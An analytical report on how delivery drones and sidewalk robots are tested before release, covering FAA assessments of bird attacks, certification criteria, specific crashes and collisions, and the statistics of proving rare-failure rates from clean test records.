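US law requires the FAA to assess the environmental effects of a delivery service before approving it. In the Florida assessment, the agency noted that birds defending their territory could attack Wing's drones as they hover at launch sites and over delivery points, and it listed the local species likely to attack.

The northern mockingbird is first on that list. It nests in the landscaping of car parks, where Wing puts its launch sites, and in the breeding season it attacks almost anything that moves, including pedestrians and sometimes cars. Red-winged blackbirds and common grackles also mob intruders while breeding, but stop in autumn and winter. The FAA expected blue jays to be the most likely to attack a hovering drone, but they pose less of a risk than mockingbirds because they need mature trees.

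The agency wrote that, without baseline data on how birds interact with drones, "an effective and sensible predictive model is not possible". That was a fair description of the evidence, but it meant Wing had a list of likely attackers and no estimate of how often they would attack.

The FAA then assessed the attacks mainly as a possible harm to birds. It concluded that the service would not significantly affect migratory birds, because it would not reduce their populations or breeding success. The wildlife chapter describes the torn foam in Canberra but does not discuss whether an attack could bring a drone down. Its main precautions are also meant to protect birds. Wing must keep its drones 1,000 feet from any bald eagle nest it learns of, and 330 feet from certain colonies of wading birds. These buffers will protect the drones too, but none is required for mockingbirds, which the FAA considered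 the most aggressive species.

Some of the reasoning on harm to wildlife is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. The FAA argued that rare species would probably avoid collisions because they would move away when disturbed by the drones, but mobbing birds fly toward them. The agency also cited the 2017 review as evidence that land mammals barely respond to drones, without mentioning in that passage that the review found birds to be the most sensitive group. A passage on endangered birds refers to the low chance of meeting a warbler, although no warbler is on the assessment's list of endangered and threatened species. The sentence probably came from an assessment for another region.

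The FAA's documents on other services deal with wildlife more briefly. The summary of findings in its nationwide assessment lists collisions with flying animals as a threat to wildlife and describes them as unlikely. For Amazon's test range in Oregon, the FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025) considers whether the MK30 drone might harm California condors, the largest birds in North America, but does not address whether a condor might damage the drone.

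This does not prove that the FAA overlooked the danger to aircraft, because these documents assess environmental effects and the agency must separately find that an operator can fly safely. But "no significant impact" does not mean that birds pose no significant risk to the service.

The FAA considered how likely a drone was to hit any one bird, which is a tiny chance, but a company needs to know how often any bird will hit any of its drones. The Florida assessment allows for up to 60,000 flights a day across the region. If the drone hovered on each flight for the 30 seconds the FAA expects at a delivery, the fleet would spend about 500 hours a day hovering over people's property. Even if birds attacked only once in 100,000 flights, Wing would see about four attacks a week at that volume. Most might only tear some foam, but the company would need to know what happens when a bird hits a propeller.

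### Dogs and sidewalk robots

Nearly all the evidence on animals and sidewalk robots is anecdotal, like the encounter with two barking dogs in Pittsburgh. Nobody seems to have measured how often dogs chase, bite or block robots, or how often a robot frightens a dog into the road.

The closest thing to an experiment is a trial by Starship and the charity Guide Dogs. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), dogs went about an ordinary day with their owners or trainers and met a robot that approached head-on, from behind or at a road crossing. None of the dogs reacted badly, and most stopped and waited for the robot to come closer. The charity planned to use the results to teach new recruits to treat robots like any other obstacle.

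That is reassuring for guide dog owners, but guide dogs are trained at length to stay calm around traffic and crowds. A terrier on a long lead might behave very differently. The charity's policy lead reasonably described the trial in Verdict as an "initial study". The trial also leaves open what an owner should do if the guide dog and the robot stop for each other.

Better figures would be easy to collect. Alexander's students in San José recorded close calls with animals on the same sheet as those with people and objects. Companies could collect thousands of hours of data by adding a similar entry to their incident logs, covering what happens around the robot as well as to it.

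### What a short trial can miss

Unlike a crane or a cable, an animal can react to an approaching drone. It may flee, attack or ignore the drone, and its response may change with experience. Velilla and colleagues cite several studies in which birds reacted less after the first flight or returned while the drone was still in the air. Mulero-Pázmány and colleagues report that near model aircraft airfields, less sensitive species got used to frequent flights, while some sensitive ones abandoned their territories or raised fewer young.

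Birds might also learn to attack more often. A delivery drone always leaves within a minute or two, so a mockingbird that attacks one will think the attack worked. None of these studies tested whether that makes a bird bolder, and researchers who fly over a nest only once or twice a season could not find out.

The season of a drone trial can matter more than the number of flights. The FAA expects bird attacks in Florida mainly from early spring to midsummer. Wing plans up to 400 deliveries a day from each launch site, so a 90-day trial at one site starting in September could include 36,000 flights and still provide almost no data on nesting mockingbirds.

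Biologists' own studies have similar gaps, usually for good reasons. The Dutch flights all took place between 19 May and 11 June, before the eggs hatched, so they don't show how parents defend chicks. Bennitt and colleagues worked outside the breeding season. *Deterrence of birds with an artificial predator, the RobotFalcon* reports on ways to scare flocks, tested on 34 days between February and November 2019. The researchers avoided rain, strong wind and the breeding season from April to July. Someone who quoted these results without the dates could easily apply them to the wrong part of the year.

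A company could cover the breeding season by running a small trial at one launch site from late winter to midsummer and recording the number of chases and contacts per hour of hovering. It would need to do this at several sites, since the gulls on Texel and Griend behaved so differently. A second spring at the same sites would show whether the local birds had got used to the drones or become more aggressive.

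## What testing before release covered and what it missed

American regulators ask for much more testing of delivery drones than of sidewalk robots. The FAA has published detailed test criteria for drones, although most operators have flown under exemptions from the usual approval. Cities limit the number of sidewalk robots and where they may run, but the companies seem to decide most of what they test.

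### The FAA's test criteria for drones

An aircraft design normally needs the FAA's approval, called a type certificate. The usual standards do not suit small drones, so the agency created a "durability and reliability" process, which the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes as the first of its kind in the world. The manufacturer flies the complete drone for many hours to see whether it fails, and the FAA does not examine each component separately. For a drone made by Wingcopter, European regulators suggested also requiring a structured process for developing critical software. The FAA declined, explaining in the Federal Register in 2022 that it wanted to judge the system as a whole and that the drone posed a low risk.

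Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Wing's Hummingbird, a drone of about 15 pounds, Wing first writes a concept of operations describing the weather, population density, airspace and number of drones per pilot for which it wants approval. It then has to fly the drone across that whole range of conditions, including the worst combinations, with pilots of ordinary skill. The drone may operate only within the limits Wing has demonstrated, so the tests effectively define its operational design domain.

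A manufacturer can therefore shorten the tests by seeking approval for fewer conditions. Wing did not request approval to fly into known icing, and neither did Amazon for its MK27-2, according to the FAA (2022). Wing must instead prohibit such flights and either set limits that keep the drone out of ice or give the drone a way to detect and escape it. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted the FAA to cover drones that run into bad weather by accident. The agency replied that testing in unapproved weather was "beyond the level of rigor needed for these aircraft". That may be reasonable for a 15-pound drone, but it means nobody has to test what happens just after the drone leaves its operational design domain.

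The FAA counts four events as failures during these tests: losing control, leaving the operating area, making an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area, and "loss of flight", which means not completing the flight as planned. Any collision or unplanned parachute landing outside the recovery area counts as a loss of flight.

Companies' public safety claims use a looser standard than certification tests do. The NTSB declined to investigate the cable strike in Waco, where the drone landed under control, but a certification test would have counted that flight as a failure. It would also have failed a Zipline drone that came down by parachute in a street in Greenville, Texas, in July 2026 (DroneXL, 2026). An industry group asked the FAA not to count a landing as a failure if the drone detected a fault and picked a safer spot. The FAA refused because it wanted to measure how often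 a drone fails separately from how much harm the failure does. Operators could usefully report failures and harm separately for their commercial flights too.

The FAA and the manufacturer agree on the required number of flight hours in a document that is separate from the criteria and not public. The number depends on how reliable the manufacturer proposes to make the drone. After a failure, the FAA decides how many hours the manufacturer must repeat and can reset the total to zero. Amazon reported that testing of the MK30 ended with 360 hours of certification flights. Federal rules reproduced by ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, require at least 150 hours of comparable flights for conventional aircraft, or 300 for those with a new type of turbine engine.

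*Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), from the standards organisation ASTM, quotes the FAA's requirements as of February 2020 and suggests the minimum test flights that would meet them. A manufacturer uses at least three drones and makes at least three flights in each kind of weather for which it wants approval. A fault that appears on one rainy flight in ten would usually not show up in three flights. The manufacturer also deliberately switches off a motor, cuts the radio link, blocks satellite positioning and powers down the control station, in most cases at a critical phase of flight.

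These tests are better at finding faults in motors and radios than faults in perception. The worst-case combinations named in the 2020 requirements involve weight, balance, wind, heat and battery load, which strain the aircraft but would not necessarily confuse a sensor. Most of the deliberate failures involve a part that stops working, whereas in the December 2024 crashes at Pendleton the lidar kept working and gave the wrong height. Manufacturers must also test any other failure they have identified as likely, but this doesn't cover failures they haven't thought of.

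Obstacle detection is optional, so a manufacturer has to demonstrate it only when requesting approval of that function. ASTM recommends considering towers and "long linear infrastructure," which presumably includes power lines, as test obstacles where they apply.

Software updates raise another difficulty because ASTM's standard assumes a finished design that does not change during the tests, while delivery companies keep changing their software. The FAA requires Wing to track every change, but the agency's criteria do not specify how much flying a new version needs. Researchers followed several applicants through the certification process for 23 months while it was still new. Their FAA-sponsored study, ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), makes eleven recommendations for improving the process.

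### Exemptions and the proposed Part 108 rule

Few delivery drones have completed this process. In September 2022, Matternet, which makes drones for carrying medical supplies, received what it believed was the first type certificate for a delivery drone, according to Aerospace America's *Matternet manufactures M2 drone for deliveries in health care, other industries*. Matternet still describes itself in *M3 Drone* as the only drone delivery company with a type certificate.

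Other operators have relied on exemptions. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* explains that a company first obtains an air carrier certificate under Part 135 of the aviation rules, then an exemption or waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight. These exemptions can be elaborate. UPS's drone subsidiary held one that covered 26 sections of the rules, and in 2023 it asked the FAA to amend several of the exemption's conditions, including number 63. The agency has been working to replace exemptions with type certificates, according to the FAA's *Operations of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Deliveries*.

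The durability and reliability criteria are therefore a good guide to what the FAA wants to see, but they do not prove what a particular operator demonstrated. The agency's list of a dozen drones with published criteria includes Amazon's MK27-2 but not the MK30.

Part 108, a proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, would remove the need for individual waivers (Daleo, 2026, *The Great Drone Debate*). The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and the law gives it until 7 December 2026 to issue a final version. The final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The proposal includes requirements for manufacturing and for reporting to the FAA (FAA, 2025, *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)*). If the final rule requires operators to report near misses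 as well as crashes, it could fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence.

The most disputed part would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances. Their pilots would be in a similar position to pedestrians in Seoul, who make room for robots that rarely move first.

### How Amazon tested the MK30

Amazon flew the MK30 for 1,070 hours on more than 6,300 flights before launch. Testing began with the drone on a tether, moved to a caged area and finished in the open at Pendleton. To prepare for light rain, engineers submerged spinning motors and sprayed the drone with water from different angles. Those tests show whether water damages the drone, but not whether its lidar mistakes rain for the ground. Amazon's test plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tested for that before launch.

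Unlike a suburb, the Pendleton range is airport land with few or no trees, and the FAA assessed it for up to 48 flights a day, all in daylight. A site like this has a dummy house or a clothesline only if someone decides to add one.

Crashes on the test range are hard to interpret. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* reports that one in 2021 set a field on fire, and that Amazon says it designs trials at the closed site to push aircraft to their limits. A crash in a hard test is useful if the company fixes the cause before it serves customers. Cheddi Skeete, a former drone project manager at Amazon, told Fortune (2022) that the company planned to test in more communities despite known problems, and that it had fired him for raising concerns. Amazon denied firing him for that reason.

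On 21 February 2025, Amazon ran a test with two hazards, meant to try the MK30's safe contingent landing during the climb after a delivery. Staff had deliberately put a cart in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered there, an employee flew a commercial drone above it. The MK30 detected that drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground nearby, then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the MK30's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

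The MK30 reacted correctly to the drone above it, but in doing so it hit the cart. It might have passed a test with only the cart or only the second drone. Its climb after the collision was a separate failure, which the NTSB did not explain. Perhaps the software was still carrying out the departure.

The test shows that engineers can examine combinations instead of waiting for them to occur in someone's yard. But it took place about three months after the MK30 began serving customers, while Amazon had suspended deliveries. It also covered the phase of flight in which the drones in Waco and Huntington Woods later hit cables. A thin cable is much harder to detect than a cart, so even a perfect result in February might not have prevented those collisions.

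### What cities require of sidewalk robots

Sidewalk robots have no national equivalent of the FAA's criteria. Chicago has mainly controlled the scale and duration of its pilot. Coco started in two wards, and Serve launched with 50 robots. By spring 2026, the two companies had about 100 robots in Chicago, according to the GRASP Lab. Glendale city staff proposed a pilot with similar limits on duration, area and number of robots.

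None of these conditions requires a robot to pass a test before it starts work, although individual permits may add technical requirements. Limits on how many robots can operate and where reduce the harm an unexpected failure can do, which is sensible when nobody knows what the failures will be. But they do little to find the failures in advance, so much of the testing happens on public pavements.

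A city could ask for a short, inexpensive demonstration in which a robot approaches a bus shelter with clean glass, meets a wheelchair user at a curb cut, and simulates a breakdown on a level crossing while staff time the company's response. All three situations have since caused trouble on real streets.

### Ten failures compared with the tests

For each failure in the table below, the verdict depends on what public documents show about the company's preparations:

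- **Hazard not listed:** no public list of hazards or test conditions included it.
- **Listed but not tested in that form:** documents show that the company knew of the hazard but tested a different version of it.
- **Tested or controlled but missed:** the company had tested for the hazard or had a safeguard against it, and the failure happened anyway.
- **Already seen in service and repeated:** the same hazard had already caused a failure in the same company's public service.

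"Unknown" means that the choice depends on a test plan that is not public.

| Failure | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dust affects Amazon's altitude sensors, Arizona, disclosed January 2025 | Hazard not listed | The FAA's criteria for Wing define adverse weather as rain, snow and icing |
| Serve robot obstructs a mobility scooter, West Hollywood, September 2025 | Tested or controlled but missed | Serve says it tests its robots around mobility devices |
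| First Amazon drone hits a crane, Tolleson, October 2025 | Tested or controlled but missed | Crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, and the drone had obstacle detection |
| Second Amazon drone hits the same crane | Already seen in service and repeated | The first strike happened nine minutes earlier |
| Amazon drone hits a cable, Waco, November 2025 | Unknown | Amazon knew about clotheslines, but its test plan is not public |
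| Amazon drone hits an apartment building, Richardson, February 2026 | Tested or controlled but missed | Planned routes and onboard detection should both keep drones away from buildings |
| Serve robot breaks a bus shelter, Chicago, March 2026 | Unknown | Serve has described its sensors, but its test plan is not public |
| Coco robot breaks a bus shelter, Chicago, March 2026 | Tested or controlled but missed | A remote operator was in control when the sensors struggled |
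| Coco robots crowd a pavement, Chicago, August 2026 | Unknown | Coco blamed a "deployment error", and its test plan is not public |
| Amazon drone hits a cable, Huntington Woods, November 2026 | Already seen in service and repeated | The Waco strike happened a year earlier |

The table omits the crashes at Pendleton because they happened during testing. It also omits the collision in Tempe, because its cause is in dispute, and the robot on the Miami railway line, because Coco described the fault only as a hardware failure.

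Some of these classifications are debatable. The FAA's definition of adverse weather leaves out dust, but Amazon may have had dust on a private list. In Richardson, the drone hit a building despite two safeguards against doing so, but a published cause might show that Amazon had never tested the relevant conditions. The second Chicago shelter incident would count as a repeat if the definition included other companies' failures.

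The hardest case is Waco, where an MK30 struck an overhead cable while climbing. Amazon has described the drone as able to avoid clotheslines during its descent. Either Amazon never tested a climb past a thin line, or it did and the drone passed. According to DroneXL, the strike came 13 days after the service opened there. That suggests overhead cables were a fairly common hazard in the area, though one event is weak evidence.

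Of the seven failures with a verdict, four got past an existing test or safeguard, two repeated an earlier failure and one involved an unlisted hazard. On this evidence, the companies foresaw most of the hazards but not how those hazards would get past their safeguards. Most of the uncertainty in the table doesn't change this conclusion. Even if neither Serve's engineers nor Coco's had listed the hazards marked unknown, only three of the ten failures would have involved an unlisted hazard.

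Repeated failures are the least excusable, because the company no longer had to predict them. Amazon's deliveries into swimming pools are another, less dangerous example. DroneXL reported that a package dropped into a pool in Richmond, Texas, on 17 August 2026 was the second in a year. Zipline's designers had evidently considered pools, since its delivery pod can tell water from concrete. DroneXL asked Amazon what it had changed after the pool delivery and after the collisions in Tolleson, Waco and Richardson, but got no answer by its deadline. Amazon may have made changes that it does not want to discuss.

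### Hindsight and missing evidence

No failure in the table has the verdict "listed but not tested in that form", probably because only a test plan can show that a company tried a thick rope but not a thin cable, or dirty glass but not clean glass. Several failures in the "missed" category may belong under this verdict instead. The distinction matters because engineers would need to repair a failed safeguard in one case and write a better test in the other.

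The available documents also tend to overstate the companies' foresight. Companies often advertise their solutions to hazards they anticipated, as Amazon did with clotheslines, but have nothing to publish about hazards they overlooked, so the resulting failures are more likely to be classed as "unknown".

Hindsight makes hazards look more obvious than they were. Using only documents written before the failure helps guard against this. ASTM named towers and long linear infrastructure as hazards in 2020, five years before the strikes in Tolleson and Waco. After the FAA proposed criteria for Wing in 2023, the Air Line Pilots Association asked in its comments for tests of whether drones can avoid buildings and other obstacles. But the association also made 30 recommendations about bad weather and 20 about batteries. Anyone who lists that many hazards will be right about some of them, and a company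 with limited time still has to decide which to test first.

The table can show why some failures escaped testing. Its greatest limitation is that it can't show what share of failures testing caught, because those caught rarely become public. A test programme that caught 990 of 1,000 hazards and one that caught 10 of 20 would each miss ten, and a table of those ten could look the same. The two Pendleton accidents are exceptions. They became public because the crashes damaged the drones badly enough for the NTSB to investigate. If the MK30 had stopped a foot above the cart in February 2025, Amazon's engineers might have learned just as much, but nobody outside the company would have heard about it.

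### Whether the failures were predictable

Vijay Kumar, the engineering dean at Penn, said delivery robots' surroundings were too unstructured for developers to predict. "There are millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong," he told reporters after the Chicago crashes. Wing and three industry groups had made a similar argument to the FAA about its proposed criteria for drones. The agency had written that tests must show a drone can avoid "any" potential hazard on the ground and that its landings "always" stay well clear of people and obstacles. They objected that no human or machine could meet that standard. The FAA replied that the words only emphasised examples of test boundaries, and that a landing was acceptable if it created no unsafe condition.

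The companies were right that no number of flights can prove a claim about "any" hazard. But the objects in the table are cranes, cables, buildings, glass shelters and a mobility scooter, all common in cities. A resident with no engineering training could have named most of them.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they describe the same events at different levels of detail. It was easy to predict that a drone might meet a crane, but not that workers would erect one directly under the route between the morning and midday scans, which is one of millions of possibilities at that level of detail. A test needs some of that detail, since someone has to place a particular crane in a particular spot, but many safeguards need much less. A rule that grounds other drones when one disappears would have protected the second drone in Tolleson, whether the first had hit a crane, a balloon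 or another aircraft.

The stranger events in the field studies also suggest that novelty was not the main cause of the failures. Hardly any test plan would include the vacuum tube that blocked a robot in Pittsburgh, but the tube did no harm because the robot stopped for it. The robots in Chicago drove into ordinary bus shelters because neither Serve's software nor Coco's operator recognised that the robot needed to stop.

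## What a clean test record can and cannot prove

Coco says none of its robots had hit a structure like a bus shelter before March 2026. That record is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has the same small chance, r, of hitting a structure in each mile it drives, regardless of what happens in other miles. The chance of a clean mile is 1 − r, so the chance of n clean miles is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

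The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so the bound is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the car industry's standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set a test distance.

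Coco's clean record covered about a million miles, so it was consistent with a true rate of anywhere from zero to about three collisions with structures per million miles. At the top of that range, a fleet that drove ten million miles a year would hit about 30 structures annually.

The bound after one collision comes from adding the chance of exactly one collision to the chance of none. The total is e^(−rn) × (1 + rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 4.74, so the bound for a million miles rises from 3 to about 4.7 per million. That is a smaller change than readers of the headlines might expect, because the clean record had never ruled out a rate of one or two per million. We also learn little about the lower end from a single collision, since the true rate could still be as low as one in 20 million miles.

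Coco would need about 580,000 more miles without a collision to bring the bound back to three per million. But a company that extends a test after a disappointing result gives itself a second chance to pass by luck. A fleet with a true rate of three collisions per million miles would have a 5% chance of passing the original test. If it were allowed another 580,000 miles after one collision, its overall chance of passing would rise to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues warn against such extensions for this reason.

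By the same arithmetic, a test range can establish little about rare failures. Amazon flew the MK30 on more than 6,300 flights before launch. Even if none had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been one per 2,100 flights, or nearly three failures a day at the 6,000 daily flights Amazon now reports. The drone's known crash rate in service is far lower, at one per 100,000 to 450,000 deliveries. To demonstrate a rate below one in 100,000 before launch, Amazon would have needed 300,000 flights without a failure, which would have taken 17 years at 48 flights a day, the most the FAA assessed for the Pendleton range.

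### Cars and life-critical software

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

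That is the easy case, because it assumes perfect driving. If the cars kill people 20% less often than human drivers do, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock add that the human fatality rate also changes during the test. In 1994, it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

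Common failures are much easier to measure. Showing that a vehicle matches human drivers would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, according to the report. Starship's robots have covered nearly 14 million miles, so the company probably has enough data for a useful injury rate. But even the largest records are too short to measure the rarest harms well. Taken at face value, Zipline's 150 million miles without a "major" incident give an upper bound of two such incidents per 100 million miles.

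Software that people's lives depend on can face far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. On average, such a system would run for about ten billion hours before failing, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

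Engineers fix bugs as they find them, but extrapolating from the improvement doesn't make the required testing short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one fix to under 0.1% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

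Their argument is about extreme targets, which a 15-pound drone need not meet. But it shows that a requirement can be so strict that no test could show whether a system meets it. A regulator who writes "one in a billion" into a drone rule is therefore asking for an argument about the design, whatever testing the rule requires.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to a type of failure that somebody has already named. A company also wants to know how likely its next incident is to be of a new type. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good drew on their wartime work on the Enigma cipher to develop a way to estimate this, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

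A hypothetical robot company has 40 incident reports. They cover robots jammed against kerbs (10 reports), flat batteries (8), blocked access ramps (5), robots tipping over (3) and wheels caught in drain grates (2). The other 12 each describe a type of incident that happened only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the total number of incidents. Here that is 12/40, or roughly 30%.

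This works because any report in the pile can be treated as if it had just arrived. Its type would be new to the company only if no other report shared it, which is true of 12 of the 40 reports.

The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. For 40 incidents, that means a typical error of up to 12 percentage points. The estimate is less stable with smaller samples. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) describe a language model that answered one question 15 times. Its answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once, so the estimate was 20%, close to the 21% that the researchers had assumed to be true. If four meanings had appeared only once, the estimate would have been 27%.

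A related formula, from Good and Toulmin, estimates how many new types of incident a company will find if it doubles its number of reports. It takes the number of types seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. The invented company found 17 types in its first 40 reports, and by this formula it should find about 11 more in the next 40, so its list is far from complete. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly argues that if there are very many rare triggers, finding enough of them before releasing a car may cost more than any company can afford.

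The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides its incidents into types. If it counted each of the ten kerb jams as its own type because the kerbs had different shapes, it would have 22 types seen once, and the estimate would rise to 55%. If it sorted all 40 reports into "stuck", "broken" and "collided", the estimate would probably be zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports the same effect in data from people wearing motion sensors. The 14 activities in the data became 78 states when the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement were also recorded. With even finer divisions, about 95% of expected use fell into states with fewer than five examples. A sensible rule is to put two incidents in the same type if the same fix would have prevented both.

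The ten public failures of drones and robots compared earlier with the companies' tests give a crude estimate of the chance that the next widely reported failure will be of a new kind. Cranes, cables and bus shelters each account for two of the ten. The dust, the mobility scooter, the apartment building and the crowd of robots appear once each, and the share of failures that appear only once, 4/10, gives an estimate of 40%. The typical error could be as large as 25 percentage points, and the estimate is probably too high because reporters prefer stories about something new. Still, the true chance is unlikely to be zero.

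Good–Turing estimates only the combined probability of all unseen types. It doesn't identify them or predict how much harm they would do, so a 30% chance of something new might mean a swan on a robot's lid or a robot on a railway line.

### Why three sensors may protect little better than one

Serve said that all three of its robot's sensor systems missed the bus shelter at the same time. If each system missed one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses were independent, all three would miss the same obstacle one time in a billion. For a robot that passed 10,000 obstacles a day, that would happen about once every 274 years.

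Engineers often correct for shared causes with the beta-factor model. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, the model attributes a share β of each component's failures to common causes and treats the remaining share, 1 − β, as random. It assumes that when a common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. If each sensor's miss rate is q, the chance that all three miss is approximately:

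βq + ((1 − β)q)³

With q at 1 in 1,000, even a small β overwhelms the second term:

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three sensors miss | Increase over independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 billion | None |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | About 1,000 times |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | About 10,000 times |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | About 100,000 times |

Clean glass could easily be such a cause. If one obstacle in 100,000 is a clean pane that all three sensors miss, these panes account for 1% of each sensor's misses. The robot that passed 10,000 obstacles a day would now have a triple miss every ten days. Most would be harmless, since the robot would usually be driving past the glass rather than into it.

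If the robot moves to a city with ten times as much clean glass, each sensor's miss rate rises only from 1 to 1.09 per 1,000, but the chance that all three miss at once rises tenfold. An engineer who tested the sensors one at a time would probably not notice any change.

Adding a different kind of sensor would help, but adding another camera would not, because the first term of the formula does not depend on the number of sensors. If an ultrasonic sensor missed only one clean pane in 100, the chance that the whole set missed an obstacle would fall from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million.

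Direct tests can seldom show that sensors fail independently. Engineers need about 3,000 trials without a miss to show that one sensor misses no more than one obstacle in 1,000. To show that three sensors all miss the same obstacle no more than once in a billion, they would need about three billion. In practice they multiply the sensors' separate miss rates, which already assumes that the sensors fail independently.

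Butler and Finelli warned about this in software. Airlines and power stations can run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for a century and probably see no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program, written by separate programmers, processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

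The beta-factor model is simple but sometimes too pessimistic, since a common cause may disable two sensors and leave the third working. The harder problem is finding a value for β. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry has worked on common-cause failures since the 1970s. Its engineers can draw on operating records, but a robot's β depends partly on how much glass a particular city has, so a value from Los Angeles could be badly wrong in Chicago.

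### Where the assumptions break

The rule of three assumes that the conditions and the software stay the same as in the test record, and that each mile is an independent trial. Delivery companies routinely violate all of these assumptions.

Conditions change in a new city, so a clean record from elsewhere may not carry over. Coco and Serve robots logged nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025, apparently without breaking a bus shelter. Those miles alone support an upper bound of about 100 such collisions per million miles, more than 30 times higher than the bound from a million miles without one.

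The season also matters, because dirt and snow can cover the glass. If the robots passed clean glass on only a tenth of their Chicago miles, the relevant record shrinks to 3,000 miles, and the upper bound on the collision rate rises to one per 1,000 miles near clean glass. A company that tests mainly in difficult conditions, on the other hand, will have a record that understates how reliable its machines are in ordinary use.

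*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version that engineers tested, so the record starts again from zero after each update. A company that drives 100,000 miles a month and updates its software monthly could then never support a claim that its failure rate is below 30 per million miles. This rule seems too strict for an update that only changes the colour of a display. But the update behind the Pendleton crashes introduced an altitude fault, which earlier flights could not have revealed.

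Machines in a shared fleet do not provide independent trials, as the two crane strikes in Tolleson showed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by treating the chance of failure just after another failure as a separate unknown. The problem also affects clean records, because a company may learn little more from ten robots driving down the same street on the same sunny afternoon than from one. If that were true across the fleet, a million miles would count as only 100,000, and the bound would be 30 per million miles.

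### Getting more from fewer miles

Engineers have several ways to strengthen a claim without driving for centuries. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten of them for driver assistance and self-driving systems and concluded that none could fully replace road tests. Each reduces the miles needed by relying on something the company must establish in another way.

A company can count evidence from before the road test. If it has checked its design carefully, it already has some confidence in its cars, and Bayesian statistics lets it combine that confidence with the results of its test miles. But expressing that confidence in a convenient mathematical form can make the conclusion too optimistic. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a more conservative method. The company states only what it can defend, for example that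 it is 90% confident its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then assumes the least favourable possibility consistent with that statement, which is that if the cars are not that safe, they are only just worse than human drivers.

A company that starts with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, has to roughly double its odds to reach 95% confidence, or 19 to 1. That takes 69 million clean miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. A company that starts with 10% confidence has to improve its odds 171-fold, which takes 476 million. By the same arithmetic, a sidewalk robot company with a justified 90% confidence that its robots were far safer than three collisions per million miles could reach 95% with about 250,000 clean miles.

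Initial confidence reduces the testing needed only if that confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning, and on how often similar systems with similar checks proved sound. A company that multiplied its sensors' miss rates as if the sensors failed independently might sincerely have claimed 99% confidence and been wrong.

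Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much a clean record still counts after a move to a new city or a change of version. Suppose the first version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the company is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more. If it is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, far more than the first version needed, because the first version began with strong evidence about its design and the new one begins with only a comparison to the first. For a company that updates its software often, careful evidence that an update has made nothing worse may therefore save more driving than anything else.

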